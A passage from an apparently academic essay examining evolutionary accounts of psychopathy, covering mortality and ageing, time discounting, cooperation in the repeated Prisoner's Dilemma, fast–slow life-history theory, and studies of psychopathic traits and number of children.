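Biologists still disagree about how to describe this. Moorad and colleagues say that extra deaths can change selection only if they fall more heavily on some ages than others. Day and Abrams (2020) replied with a counterexample in *Density Dependence, Senescence, and Williams' Hypothesis*. In it, danger and crowding both affect all ages equally, but danger still favours faster ageing because crowding reduces only fertility, not survival.

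The counterexample is valid, and even Moorad and colleagues accept that danger speeds up ageing if births rise to make up for the deaths, but they object to treating this as the general case. André and Rousset (2020), in *Does extrinsic mortality accelerate the pace of life?*, add that even where the popular prediction holds, the popular explanation is wrong, because danger changes the pace of life through its effect on competition, not by leaving little time to reproduce.

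The effect of extra deaths also depends on the age at which they occur. Moorad and colleagues show that extra deaths among the young strengthen selection for adult survival, whereas extra deaths among adults can weaken selection for survival at later ages. The ocean quahog, a clam that can live for more than 500 years, fits this pattern. Its young often fail to establish themselves, but as few as 2% of adults die each year. Field studies of predators have had mixed results. Opossums on an island with fewer predators aged more slowly than those on the mainland, but guppies aged more slowly where predators killed more of them.

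"Dangerous" is therefore too vague a description of our ancestors' surroundings, because a place where infants die of fever and a place where young men kill each other could select for opposite patterns of ageing. De Vries and colleagues also point out that human populations have grown in very different ways over their history, and that it is unclear which conditions were typical. Their models describe evolution over generations, whereas much of the human theory is about children adjusting to the danger around them. Few models of human life histories cover such adjustment.

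### The cost of waiting

Poor people tend to discount the future more steeply than rich people. Mell and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't rely on the danger common in poor places. A fisherman who gets a net next year instead of today loses a year's catch, even if the net is certain to arrive. They call this loss a waiting cost.

In their model, people first use everything they produce to build up capital, which includes muscle, skills, shelter and tools. Later they switch entirely to reproduction. Each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before. If capital does not affect the risk of death, the best discount rate during the building phase equals the extra yearly output from one more unit of capital. Mortality does not affect this rate, because a person who dies before reproducing leaves no descendants whether the reward came early or late. The discount rate equals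 the death rate only after the switch to reproduction.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a person with capital *c* produces 0.4√*c* a year and reinvests all of it. The discount rate is then 0.2/√*c*, which is 20% a year for someone with 1 unit and 4% for someone with 25. Both rates fall as capital accumulates. A reward delayed by ten years keeps 33% of its value for the poorer person and 71% for the richer one. If waiting ten years doubled the reward, the poorer person should still take it now and the richer one should wait, even if both face the same 2% risk of death.

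The model predicts that even poor people will be patient where extra capital would achieve little. It also predicts that the most impatient people will be the most averse to risk, because someone with little capital loses more from a setback than they gain from an equal windfall. Waiting costs are therefore a poor explanation for any life history that combines impatience with recklessness.

Du Buisson de Courson (2026), in *The desperation threshold*, objects that someone who is short of food today will probably be short next year too. Present need justifies impatience in Mell and colleagues' model only if people expect their situation to improve, and many very poor people don't. Du Buisson de Courson instead proposes a threshold, such as the income needed to avoid eviction. Money is most valuable to someone right at the threshold. By next year that person's situation will probably have improved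 or worsened, so the same money is less likely to determine which side of the threshold they are on. People slightly above the threshold should be patient, to guard against falling below it.

*Take the money now or later?* (2023), a report on a study published by the American Psychological Association, fits this account. In the study, people short of money or time favoured quick gains only when the shortage threatened their more immediate needs. Need can also change within days, as hunger does, while a neighbourhood's death rate hardly changes in that time. If need is the main cause of impatience, a poor man in a safe town should be more impatient than a rich man in a violent one.

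### When does cheating pay?

Long-term cooperation and reciprocity depend on future rewards, as Del Giudice and colleagues note, so impatience can undermine them whatever its cause. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can be used to work out how much players must value future rewards for cooperation to be worthwhile.

Two players meet round after round. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 5. Each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Let *w* be the weight a player gives the next round relative to the present one, so that the round after next counts *w*², and so on.

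Cooperating for ever is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*)

Cheating now is worth 5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*)

Cooperation is at least as good as cheating when

3 / (1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so cooperating is worth at least as much as cheating when *w* is at least 0.5. The cheat gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in every later round, and when *w* is 0.5 the later losses add up to 2. When *w* is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and cheating 14. When *w* is 0.3, cooperating is worth 4.3 points and cheating 5.4.

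Permanent retaliation is the harshest punishment in this game, so sustaining cooperation with a milder punishment requires more patience. If the players go back to cooperating after two rounds of mutual defection, *w* must be at least 0.62. If retaliation is permanent but the partner notices only one cheat in ten, *w* must be at least 0.91.

The weight *w* combines the chance of surviving, the chance of meeting the same partner again, and how much the player values later rewards. If ten years pass between rounds, as when one family helps to raise another's children and hopes for help in return, the survival figures from earlier apply, so cooperation is the better strategy at 0.82 but cheating is better at 0.35. If the rounds are a year apart, the weights are 0.98 and 0.90, and cooperation is better in both places. Danger might undermine slow exchanges of favours, but it can hardly explain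 cheating in everyday dealings.

Harpending and Sobus's travelling con man has a low *w* for a different reason: he will soon be gone. Even a perfectly patient person should cheat a partner they have only a 40% chance of meeting again.

### Patience without care

The players in this game care only about their own points, but they still cooperate indefinitely if *w* is 0.5 or more.

Concern for the partner lowers the threshold. Suppose a player values her partner's points at a fifth of her own, and a cooperator who gets cheated earns nothing. Mutual cooperation is now worth 3.6 to her, mutual defection 1.2 and cheating still 5, so she cooperates if the weight she places on the future is above 0.37. If she values her partner's points at two-thirds of her own or more, she has no reason to cheat a cooperator even if they will never meet again. Care and patience can therefore partly substitute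 for each other.

The joint-selection hypothesis depends on this sort of interaction. Where partners seldom meet again, cheating earns more, but a caring person would pass up the gain, and so would someone who treated every relationship as permanent. But an uncaring person who judges the odds correctly does not need to be impatient, because he already gives little weight to an unlikely next round. He can also cooperate when he finds a lasting partner, whereas someone with built-in impatience would cheat that partner too and collect 14 points instead of 30. So this argument supports built-in impatience only if our ancestors were bad at judging which relationships would last.

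Impatience makes cheating advantageous for people who don't care about their partners, but not caring about a partner doesn't lower *w*. A man can be indifferent to his business partner's welfare and still want to be rich at seventy. Engineers choose a similar weight directly in many artificial agents and call it the discount factor.

A patient egoist cooperates for as long as it benefits him. With a *w* of 0.9, he would turn down a one-off betrayal worth 20 points, because he would lose more than that in future cooperation, but he would accept one worth 22.

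## What makes psychopathy look like a fast life history?

The models of danger and waiting compare whole populations, or abstract players who differ only in how much weight they give the future. They don't explain why one person grows up callous and impulsive when most people in the same town do not. Psychologists have tried to explain this by comparing individuals on the fast–slow scale that biologists use to compare species.

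### From species to people

Mammal species that mature early also tend to have many small young, invest little in each one and die early, while elephants do the opposite. *Rethinking the Fast-Slow Continuum of Individual Differences* (Del Giudice, 2020) reports that this fast-slow scale typically accounts for 70–80% of the variation in mammals' life-history traits, or 30–50% when researchers allow for body size.

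In 1985 the psychologist J. Philippe Rushton suggested that people might differ from one another along the same scale. In 1991 Jay Belsky and colleagues proposed that harsh parenting and family conflict lead children to mature early, act impulsively and exploit others. Aurelio José Figueredo and colleagues then looked for the scale in questionnaires and found that answers about quite different parts of life tended to go together. They called the general tendency the K-factor, because ecologists had described slow species as "K-selected". People with high K-factor scores plan ahead, persist, help others, have secure relationships and take little interest in casual sex. *An Evolutionary Life History Framework for Psychopathology* (Del Giudice, 2014) recounts this history and builds on it.

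Researchers also changed what they measured when they moved from species to people. Biologists had compared species by age at maturity, number of young and lifespan. The questionnaires for people covered foresight, trust and generosity, which may affect when people have children and how many, but are not life-history traits themselves.

Del Giudice justifies including these traits by arguing that the parts of a strategy must suit each other. An animal that breeds early, competes hard for mates and will probably die soon benefits from aggression. It would waste energy maintaining its body for an old age it is unlikely to reach. Exploiting others also suits a fast life, because the benefits of cooperation take longer to arrive.

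Psychopathy seems to fit this description. Finding new partners takes time away from raising children, and psychopathic people tend to start having sex early, have many short relationships and invest little in partners or children. Risk-taking can win status and mates, and a person who feels no guilt can leave a family without feeling much distress. Del Giudice therefore suggests that weak empathy, lack of guilt and impulsivity may be "design features" of an extreme fast strategy, even though they look like damage. Because men can gain more children from extra partners than women can, the theory also predicts that psychopathy will be more common in men, as it is.

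It is less clear whether such a strategy attracts mates. In Brazil's *Psychopathy as a Conditional Reproductive Strategy in Boys and Men*, peers more often named boys with psychopathic traits as people they would like to date. But these boys were also less helpful, which reduced their appeal.

### Fast spectrum disorders

Del Giudice placed psychopathy in a broad class he named fast spectrum disorders. These conditions tend to go with impulsivity, discounting the future, risk-taking, early puberty and a harsh or unpredictable childhood. The class includes conduct disorder and antisocial personality disorder, but also schizophrenia and some eating disorders. Slow spectrum disorders go with restraint, caution and a safe childhood, and include autism and perfectionistic eating disorders.

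He describes several ways a fast strategy could lead to a diagnosis. Psychiatrists may call a strategy a disorder because it harms others, even if it brings the person many descendants. Someone may inherit so much of a useful trait that it harms them, or a fast life may expose them to infections and other damage. A strategy may also ruin many of those who follow it, as Mealey thought psychopathy did. Most male elephant seals that fight for mates end up worse off, but the winners father so many pups that fighting is still worthwhile on average.

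A study by Ullrich and colleagues found that psychopathic traits went with lower status and less wealth. Del Giudice argues in response that if a few psychopathic people do extremely well, an overall correlation with wealth is weak evidence about whether the strategy works. That argument is reasonable for wealth, but it would not defend the theory if psychopathic people had a low average number of descendants, because selection acts on that average, which already includes the few who do extremely well.

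The classification also predicts that disorders from the same spectrum should occur together more often than disorders from different ones. Schizophrenia and autism are in opposite spectra, yet Zietsch and Sidari (2019), in *A critique of life history approaches to human trait covariation*, point out that the genetic influences on most psychiatric disorders, including these two, overlap. Del Giudice had allowed that both categories might mix several conditions, which reduces the conflict but also makes the prediction harder to test.

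### How danger might blunt fear and concern

In 2011 Del Giudice and two colleagues proposed the Adaptive Calibration Model, which describes how a dangerous childhood could produce a fearless and unemotional adult. As Ene and colleagues apply it to psychopathy, the steps are roughly these:

1. A child lives with violence, neglect or other serious threats.
2. The threats repeatedly set off the stress response. The autonomic nervous system speeds up the heart, and a chain of glands called the hypothalamic–pituitary–adrenal (HPA) axis releases stress hormones.
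3. Frequent activation changes how active certain genes are, and this alters hormone levels. In some children the system becomes unresponsive. Inherited differences affect which children this happens to, and the model expects more boys than girls among them.
4. The child grows into someone who feels little fear and barely reacts to disapproval or shame.
5. Risky competition, antisocial conduct and impulsive acts follow, because the feelings that restrain other people are weak.

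On this account, the change is useful in a dangerous place because it keeps constant stress from wearing the person down and lets them take risks that a frightened person would avoid. Consistent with this, Ene and colleagues cite evidence that people with psychopathic traits suffer less post-traumatic stress.

The model improves on general talk of fast strategies because it explains both fearlessness and indifference to what others think with a single bodily change. But a man could shrug off everyone's disapproval and still hate to see a child hurt, so the model can explain callousness only if empathy also depends on the stress system. Its account of short-termism is also incomplete. An unresponsive stress system could well explain thrill-seeking and indifference to punishment, but it is less clear why it would make a person discount delayed rewards steeply, since a calm person can wait for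 money at least as easily as a nervous one.

The model is hard to test physiologically. Mealey's primary sociopaths also have underreactive nervous systems, but they inherit them, so a slow heart rate is compatible with both theories. Del Giudice (2020) adds that the relation between danger and HPA reactivity should be curved, and that both fast and slow people can have high or low reactivity. A study that finds no straight-line relation therefore doesn't refute the model. To test it, researchers would have to measure people whose childhoods ranged from very safe to very dangerous.

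There is better evidence for the more general claim that upbringing matters. Ene and colleagues describe an adoption study of 561 families in which biological mothers' antisocial behaviour predicted callous, unemotional traits in their children at 27 months, even though the mothers had no contact with them. Praise and encouragement from the adoptive mother weakened this link. The design separates inheritance from upbringing, which most studies cannot do. It shows that warmth protects children, but not that danger shuts down their stress response.

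*Dark childhood, dark personality* (2025) looked at harsh treatment directly and found that psychological aggression and severe assault by parents each predicted psychopathy scores. It concluded that, overall, a bad childhood plays a modest part. Even this may overstate the effect of the treatment, because aggressive parents also pass on their genes.

### The questionnaire evidence

Most of the evidence that psychopathic people live fast comes from surveys, many of them of students. These surveys usually measure psychopathy as part of the "Dark Triad", along with narcissism (grandiosity and self-centredness) and Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation). In the first study of Jonason, Koenig and Tost's *Living a Fast Life* (2010), with 246 participants, a life-history questionnaire correlated with psychopathy but not with the other two traits. The second study, with 321 participants, found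 the same overall pattern using a delay-discounting choice about money and reports of risk-taking instead of the questionnaire. Jonason and Tost's *I just cannot control myself* likewise found that people with higher psychopathy scores had less self-control and tended to discount future consequences.

The largest of these studies, Jonason, Foster and colleagues' *The Dark Triad Traits from a Life History Perspective in Six Countries* (2017), used two measures. Students in three countries completed the Mini-K, a 20-statement short version of Figueredo's questionnaire. It includes statements such as "I avoid taking risks", and high scores indicate a slow life history. Students in the other three countries rated 12 statements about how much they consider the future consequences of their actions.

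| Students | Measure | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| United States (331) | Mini-K | −0.38 |
| Brazil (306) | Mini-K | −0.27 |
| Hungary (300) | Mini-K | −0.38 |
| Australia (310) | Future consequences | −0.29 |
| Japan (351) | Future consequences | −0.13 |
| Russia (371) | Future consequences | −0.18 |

When the researchers pooled the countries, psychopathy correlated at −0.37 with the Mini-K and −0.27 with consideration of future consequences, accounting for about 14% and 7% of the variation in those measures. The 7% is probably too high for individuals. The average correlation within the three countries is only about −0.20, so some of the pooled correlation seems to come from differences between countries.

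Machiavellianism was also associated with faster scores, but not after Jonason and colleagues controlled for psychopathy, so manipulativeness does not by itself predict a faster score. Narcissism was associated with slower scores.

Davis, Visser and colleagues (2019), in *The Relations between Life History Strategy and Dark Personality Traits*, found much the same in 366 young adults. When several dark traits were analyzed together, psychopathy and taking risks for status predicted a fast strategy, while narcissism predicted a slow one. Many people who score high on psychopathy or narcissism score fairly high on the other too, so the traits' opposite effects partly mask each other until researchers separate them. Everyday sadism, or enjoyment of cruelty, did not reliably improve the prediction once the other traits were included, though this may be because it overlaps too much with psychopathy.

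Psychopathy may have both fast and slow parts. McDonald (2010), in *A Life History Approach to the Two Factor Model of Psychopathy*, divided it into impulsive antisociality and fearless dominance. Impulsive antisociality looked fast because it went with mating effort, aggression, impulsivity and less educational success. McDonald described fearless dominance as slow. The quality of people's family relationships predicted which of the two they showed, but the resources they had as children did not.

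This is weaker evidence for a patient kind of callousness than it may seem. Fearless dominance is close to what Patrick calls boldness, and a bold person can be kind. The argument that it belongs to a slow life history also depends partly on its link with self-monitoring, the habit of adjusting one's behaviour to an audience. That habit would be just as useful in a fast life history, for example to a travelling con man.

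Dolan (2025), in *New research frames psychopathy as a potential survival adaptation*, describes a recent study by Vlad Burtaverde and colleagues, *Childhood trauma and life history strategies*, in which 270 students, most of them women and about 20 years old on average, answered questions about childhood abuse and neglect, the Dark Triad and life history. Those who reported more trauma had faster strategies, and this link was stronger in people with higher psychopathy scores. Narcissism was the only dark trait with a significant direct relation to life history, and it again went with a slow strategy. Psychopathy had no significant direct relation, which fits poorly with the earlier surveys.

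Burtaverde and colleagues interpret psychopathy as a trait that helps people survive adversity. Their study could not test this, since it measured neither survival nor reproduction. Participants also recalled their childhoods while describing their adult personalities, and someone with a bleak view of other people may remember their childhood as harsher than it was.

### Measuring the same thing twice

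Psychopathy questionnaires measure callous attitudes and impulsivity. People who take risks, don't plan and have poor relationships get low scores on life-history questionnaires. A man who says he acts on impulse and neglects his friends will therefore tend to score high on psychopathy and low on the life-history questionnaire, and the two scores will correlate whether or not natural selection links the traits. The High-K Strategy Scale, which Burtaverde and colleagues used, has the same problem because it covers future planning and social capital.

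Some surveys use psychopathy scores as a measure of a fast life history, including the one described in PsyPost's *Childhood instability primes women for fast reproductive strategies via psychopathy and impulsivity*. Such surveys can show that unhappy childhoods go with psychopathy, but they can't test whether psychopathy is part of a fast life history, because their measures already count it as one.

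Zietsch and Sidari find a similar circularity in how researchers decide which traits are fast. Some researchers have classed neuroticism as fast because it tends to correlate with supposedly fast traits in questionnaires, and then cited that correlation as support for the theory. Yet neurotic people worry and avoid risks, which one might expect of a slow strategy. A similar problem can arise with crime if planning and impulsivity both count as support for the theory, because then neither tests it. In reviewing the case for psychopathy as an evolved strategy, McDonald cites research on prisoners suggesting that psychopaths often plan their crimes for gain, while other writers cite their impulsivity.

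The correlation is not entirely circular, because psychopathic people also chose differently between sums of money in *Living a Fast Life*, and that task shares no wording with a psychopathy questionnaire. But Del Giudice notes that dislike of risk tends to be measured as impulsivity in laboratory discounting tasks of this kind, and that people's own reports of their impulsivity predict drug use and sexual behaviour much better than the tasks do.

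He accepts the main complaint, however, and says researchers must check supposed life-history traits against tangible outcomes, such as the age at which people have children. Copping, Campbell and colleagues, in *The Psychometric Evaluation of Human Life Histories*, also warn against relying on total scores from questionnaires that combine many different things. Zietsch and Sidari cite studies, some by Copping, which found that people's reports about their life histories do not fit a single fast–slow scale.

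### Can a pattern among species describe people?

Daniel Nettle and Willem Frankenhuis criticized the whole approach in 2019. Biologists who study life histories build mathematical models and test them against differences in ecology. According to Ene and colleagues' summary of the criticism, psychologists have instead relied on intuition about which traits would suit which strategy. Del Giudice largely agrees that the psychological research has lost touch with the mathematics.

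Sear (2020), in *Do human 'life history strategies' exist?*, sees value in studying how reproduction trades off against health and how surroundings shape human lives, but argues that research on people has moved away from its origins in biology. Sear also reports that evolutionary researchers disagree about how far behaviour correlates with life-history traits at all. If the link is weak, an impulsive person need not mature early or have children young. Most of the psychological research also comes from educated Western populations, which are poorly suited to studying the effects of high mortality.

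Zietsch and Sidari make a more basic objection, that differences between species and differences between individuals have different causes. People are taller than rabbits because selection acted differently on their ancestors over many generations, while a man is taller than his brother mainly because he happened to inherit a different mixture of their parents' genes. Selection can build a species that combines large bodies with long parental care because its members breed only with each other. Within a population, the mixing of genes in each generation breaks up such combinations.

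Suppose, as the joint-selection hypothesis does, that people with genes for both callousness and impatience have more children than people with only one of the two. Their children inherit a random half of each parent's genes, so the two sets of genes begin to separate. If people mate at random, the association between two genes on different chromosomes halves every generation, and selection has to keep restoring it. Zietsch and Sidari's simulations suggest that even extreme selection would produce only a weak and temporary correlation between traits that depend on thousands of genes.

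Del Giudice answers that selection that persists for long enough may favour genes that affect both traits together, so that reshuffling cannot separate them. Hormones are a plausible means, since testosterone acts on many tissues at once and helps regulate the balance between mating and parenting in vertebrates. Thousands of genes could influence its level or effects. Everyone would then inherit roughly the same coordinating system, but people would differ in how it is set. This makes joint selection possible, but to show that it happened, researchers would need to find a system that sets callousness and impatience together.

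The setting could also come from childhood, as in the Adaptive Calibration Model, but twin studies cast doubt on this. Twins who grow up together share their parents' income, quarrels and neighbourhood. If these set a child's strategy, the twins should be more alike than their genes alone would predict. Zietsch and Sidari cite an estimate by Figueredo and colleagues that genes account for 65% of the variation in the K-factor and the shared home for none.

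Del Giudice calls this a major challenge. He suggests that some children are more sensitive than others, so the same home may change one child and not another. He also points to natural experiments in which children who lived through disasters such as earthquakes matured earlier. Disasters strike families regardless of their genes, so this is good evidence that extreme danger can speed up development. It is still unclear whether ordinary hardship does the same.

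Research on other animals offers little support for a fast–slow scale among individuals of the same species. Zietsch and Sidari describe a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of 0.06 between traits that should go together on such a scale, and 0.02 among vertebrates.

Del Giudice thinks many of these studies took a tentative list of fast traits and applied it to species in which nobody had checked what the traits did. He also argues that chance keeps such correlations low. Suppose luck determines half of the variation in lifespan, and a trait explains a quarter of the rest. If researchers measure the trait with 80% reliability, its correlation with lifespan will be only 0.32. Differences in health and resources can also hide a trade-off, because a healthy, well-resourced animal may do well at both mating and parenting.

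These points are all fair, but Del Giudice also expects curved relations, and together they leave few results that would count against the theory. Researchers can fix this by saying in advance which relation they expect, and in which species or surroundings. Woodley of Menie, Luoto and colleagues defend the theory more firmly. They reanalysed both the cross-species comparisons and the human genetic data, and dispute four of Zietsch and Sidari's main claims.

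### Prediction or new label?

If "fast" only means impulsive, exploitative and promiscuous, calling psychopathic people fast restates what psychopathy is. The theory is more informative if danger causes these traits. Even then, danger might produce callousness and impulsivity separately. A child might become impatient because promised rewards rarely arrive, and callous because the people nearby are untrustworthy. The two traits would then tend to occur together even if neither had ever made the other more useful.

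To see how strong this effect could be, suppose half of all children grow up in dangerous homes, where 30% become callous and 30% become impulsive. In safe homes, 10% develop each trait. Within each kind of home, the two traits are independent. Overall, 20% of people have each trait, so chance alone would give 4% of people both. In this example 5% have both, the average of 9% in dangerous homes and 1% in safe ones. The correlation between the traits is only 0.06, and it disappears among people from equally dangerous homes. If callousness and impulsivity work as one strategy, they should still be correlated among those people.

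Twin studies suggest that shared danger has a small effect. Del Giudice reports that the environment siblings share accounts for less than 10% of the variation among adults in most traits of this kind. If it accounts for 10% of the variation in both callousness and impulsivity, it can produce a correlation of at most 0.10 between them. The two factors of the psychopathy checklist correlate moderately, so most of that correlation must have other sources, such as genes, experiences siblings don't share, or overlap in what the factors measure.

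The finding most relevant to the joint-selection hypothesis comes from a community study by Janko Međedović, described by Ene and colleagues. The study linked a harsh childhood to more mate-seeking, shorter relationships and less parenting, and these links were especially strong in people with little empathy. This suggests that callous people respond to danger differently from others, which is the kind of interaction the hypothesis requires. But the study examined mating and parenting, so it doesn't show whether callous people from dangerous homes also become especially impatient.

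The theory is also hard to disprove. A callous person who acts rashly looks fast, and one who plans carefully can be classed as slow, as McDonald classes fearless dominance. Both fit the theory unless theorists specify beforehand which callous people should be patient. For now, the fast–slow scale mostly gives the pairing of callousness and impulsivity a new name and a plausible cause in early danger. It does not show that the two traits ever depended on each other to succeed.

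## Do people high in psychopathic traits leave more descendants?

Questionnaires can show that psychopathic people appear to follow a fast life-history strategy, but the strategy succeeds only if it leaves descendants. Ene and colleagues point out that most research on this question measures something else, such as sexual partners, sexual fantasies or the impression a person makes on strangers. These are weak stand-ins where people use contraception, since a man can have thirty partners and no children.

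Children are a better measure, and grandchildren are better still, because they exist only if the children survived and had children themselves. In the past, the two counts could differ considerably. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, traced the families of 437 Finnish women born between 1709 and 1815. The number of grandchildren kept rising with the number of births among landowners, but the gain tailed off after about seven births among the landless. *The impact of parental investment on lifetime reproductive success in Iceland* found a correlation of 0.63 between numbers of children and grandchildren for Icelanders born between 1700 and 1920, which leaves about 60% of the variation in grandchildren unexplained.

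The timing of births also matters, because early births count for more in a growing population and late births in a shrinking one. Even a count of grandchildren shows only what selection favours today, and contraception and medicine may have changed that a great deal.

### A link that appears only after adjustment

*Adaptiveness of dark personalities* (Međedović and Hromatko, 2025) reports the most representative survey so far, covering 690 adults in Croatia aged 21 to 66. A polling company selected them to match the national population. Participants reported how many children they had and rated seven statements for each of the Dark Triad traits and for sadism.

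In Međedović and Hromatko's study, psychopathy had almost no raw correlation with number of children. After they held the other three traits constant, along with sex, age, education, socioeconomic status and size of settlement, people with higher psychopathy scores had more children.

| Trait | Correlation with psychopathy | Raw correlation with number of children | Adjusted coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
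| Psychopathy | – | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| Sadism | 0.55 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Narcissism | 0.52 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.36 | −0.12 | −0.06 |

The last two columns use different scales, so only their signs are comparable. In this kind of model, a coefficient of 0.17 means each extra point on the five-point psychopathy scale goes with about 19% more children. With a standard error of 0.08, the plausible range is 1% to 39%.

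The change of sign comes mainly from sadism. People who score high on psychopathy tend to score high on sadism too, and sadistic people had fewer children. In the raw figures, this hides whatever else psychopathy does. The standard formula for holding sadism constant gives psychopathy a coefficient of

(−0.01 + 0.18 × 0.55) / (1 − 0.55²) ≈ 0.13

The product 0.18 × 0.55, about 0.10, is the loss associated with psychopathic people's extra sadism. Adding it back to −0.01 gives about 0.09. Holding all three other traits constant gives about 0.17 on the same scale, so the association with psychopathy becomes positive even before adjusting for age or education.

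The adjusted figure compares people who differ in psychopathy but are equally sadistic, manipulative and narcissistic. Selection acts on all of a person's traits together, so this comparison alone can't show whether selection favors psychopathy. If the four traits are about equally heritable and share genes to the extent that their scores overlap, the reproductive disadvantages of the other three cancel the advantage of psychopathy, and selection leaves the average level of psychopathy roughly unchanged.

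The adjustment may also change what the psychopathy score measures. Someone who enjoys other people's pain can hardly be very concerned about it, so holding sadism constant probably removes some of the callousness from the score, and recklessness makes up more of what remains. The positive coefficient might then mean only that reckless people have more children.

Many participants were also young enough to have more children. If psychopathic people start and stop having children early, they could have more than other people at 30 but the same number by 60. In one analysis they had their first child slightly earlier, but in another the link fell just short of statistical significance. Međedović and Hromatko consider their evidence on sadism stronger, because sadism was associated with fewer children in every analysis.

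### Manipulators and reckless people

Studies that measure the parts of psychopathy separately are more informative than those that use total scores, although most are small. Međedović, Petrović and colleagues (2017), in *Interpersonal and Affective Psychopathy Traits Can Enhance Human Fitness*, studied 181 male convicts. Men who scored high on the interpersonal facet, which covers deceit and manipulation, had more children, while those who scored high on the other facets, including the emotional facet, which covers callousness, had fewer.

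The disadvantage of the emotional facet depended on upbringing. Ene and colleagues report that convicts with these traits had more children if their parents had abused drugs or alcohol. This fits the idea that callousness helps people from harsh homes, though it was one of several interactions the researchers tested.

*Complex Relations Between Psychopathy and Fitness May Indicate Adaptive Trade-Offs* used a sample of 187 people who had finished having children and whose average age was 66.5. Interpersonal traits again went with more children, but also with fewer grandchildren. Counting only children would have suggested that manipulative people leave more descendants. The evidence is indirect, though, because the psychopathy scores came from a general personality questionnaire.

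*Lifetime offspring and the Dark Triad* (Carter, Lyons and Brewer, 2018) reports the clearest evidence that people higher in psychopathy tend to have fewer children. The researchers recruited 314 people online, mostly from Britain, the United States and Canada. Psychopathy correlated with number of children at −0.30 in men and −0.42 in women. After the researchers controlled for age, income, relationship status and the other two Dark Triad traits, the coefficients were −0.16 and −0.26.

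On average, participants were 35 years old and had only 0.56 children, so the result is weak evidence about final family size. It still fits poorly with the fast life-history account, because people who reproduce early should have more children than others at 35, even if the others catch up later.

Carter and colleagues did not measure sadism, so their psychopathy scores may include some of its effect. But leaving sadism out of the Croatian calculation only lowers psychopathy's coefficient from 0.17 to about 0.07, which is still positive, so the two samples probably differ in other ways too.

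Other results vary with the people studied. Carter and colleagues describe a study of Spanish outpatients with personality disorders, in which psychopathy-like traits were unrelated to number of children. Kara-Yakoubian (2023), in *Psychopathic men have more children, study finds*, reports on a community sample in which psychopathic men had more children but psychopathic women did not. PsyPost's *Fertility outcomes differ among dark tetrad traits in criminal populations* reports that among Serbian prisoners, psychopathy and a long, varied criminal career were both associated with fewer children. Imprisonment could explain part of this, since a man who spends his twenties in prison has fewer chances to start a family.

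The evidence for a link with having more children is therefore strongest for manipulativeness and among the weakest for an impulsive, irresponsible lifestyle. But the evidence for manipulativeness comes mainly from one research group's small samples, and in the only one of these studies that counted grandchildren, more manipulative people had fewer of them.

### Early death, illness and neglected children

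Ene and colleagues' review found that high psychopathy scores predict more illness and earlier death, especially high scores for the impulsive traits of antisocial conduct and a reckless lifestyle. The children of people with these traits also have more illness and higher mortality. In the sample of older adults, lifestyle traits were associated with health problems in participants' children, while participants with interpersonal traits had fewer health problems themselves.

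Carter and colleagues cite research linking psychopathy to sexually transmitted disease and, in women, to miscarriage and pain during sex. Sexually transmitted disease can cause infertility, so promiscuity can reduce the number of children a person has.

Psychopathic parents also invest less in their children. *Psychopathic men have an extreme focus on mating* (Manis, 2022) describes a study suggesting that people high in psychopathy concentrate on mating and often avoid investing in their children or their own upkeep. According to IFLScience's *Men with psychopathic traits tend to become parasitic fathers*, men with stronger psychopathic traits were more likely to be parents but gave their children less time and energy. Ene and colleagues cite similar findings based on reports from parents and their adult children. They add that psychopathic people may pay less towards their children's upkeep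 and tend to prefer partners who are also uninterested in parenting.

Neglect only slightly reduces a parent's number of descendants where nearly every child survives, but it could have reduced it far more in the past. *Divergent selection on, but no genetic conflict over, female and male timing* describes a historical population in which only about 65% of children lived to 15. At that rate, a devoted father with three children would have 1.95 surviving children on average. A neglectful father with four would have fewer than that if his children's chance of surviving fell below 49%.

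Nobody knows how far a psychopathic father would have lowered that chance. A mother, grandparents or neighbours might have made up for his absence, and Ene and colleagues found no strong evidence that psychopathic parents endanger their children's lives. Modern family sizes could be misleading in either direction, because medicine and social support protect the children of neglectful parents, while contraception removes much of the reproductive benefit of having many partners.

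The best evidence would come from small-scale societies, especially hunter-gatherers, whose way of life is closest to that of most of our ancestors. When Ene and colleagues published their review in 2022, no study had assessed psychopathy in any such society. They expect psychopathy to be a disadvantage there. Many hunter-gatherers live in camps of 30 to 40 people, share food because hunting is unreliable, and shun those who do not cooperate. Among the BaYaka of Congo, people with larger social networks are better nourished and have more children, so people who lose friends might have fewer children.

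Carter and colleagues point out that sexually transmitted disease is less common in small, traditional societies, so promiscuity may do psychopathic people less harm there. Without measurements, no one can say which effect is larger.

### Do violent psychopaths spare their relatives?

Relatives share genes, so a man who harms his brother or daughter also damages his genetic legacy. In *Nepotistic Patterns of Violent Psychopathy*, Krupp, Sewall and colleagues (2012) used this to compare two views of psychopathy. They argued that psychopathic men should be more likely than other violent men to attack relatives if psychopathy is a mental disorder that disrupts normal restraint, but no more likely if it is an adaptation for exploiting others.

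Researchers examined the case files of 289 violent men assessed at a Canadian psychiatric centre. In 41 cases the victim was a blood relative. Men with higher PCL-R scores tended to have less closely related victims, even after the researchers excluded sexual assaults.

Opportunity explains part of the pattern. Psychopathic men were less likely to live with relatives, and when the researchers excluded the 49 men in the sample who did, the link weakened and lost statistical significance (*p* = 0.065). Motive could also matter, because a man who is violent for money or sex will mostly choose victims outside his family, whether or not he has an evolved tendency to protect his kin.

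The comparison group is also a problem, because a man with a low psychopathy score might reach a psychiatric centre after attacking his mother during a psychotic episode. Krupp and colleagues reply that if psychopathy is itself a disorder, then every man in the psychopathic group should have disturbed restraint towards relatives, which ought to favour the disorder hypothesis. But this assumes that all mental disorders weaken this restraint, which a defender of the disorder view need not accept.

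The study is better evidence against one version of the disorder view than it is that psychopathy is an adaptation. Krupp and colleagues also found some psychopathic violence hard to explain as self-interest, because attacking male strangers brings little obvious gain and invites retaliation. They suggest it may be spite, which selection can favour if it harms rivals who carry competing genes. More simply, some of this violence may just be impulsive and may never have benefited anyone.

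### Antisocial conduct and early parenthood

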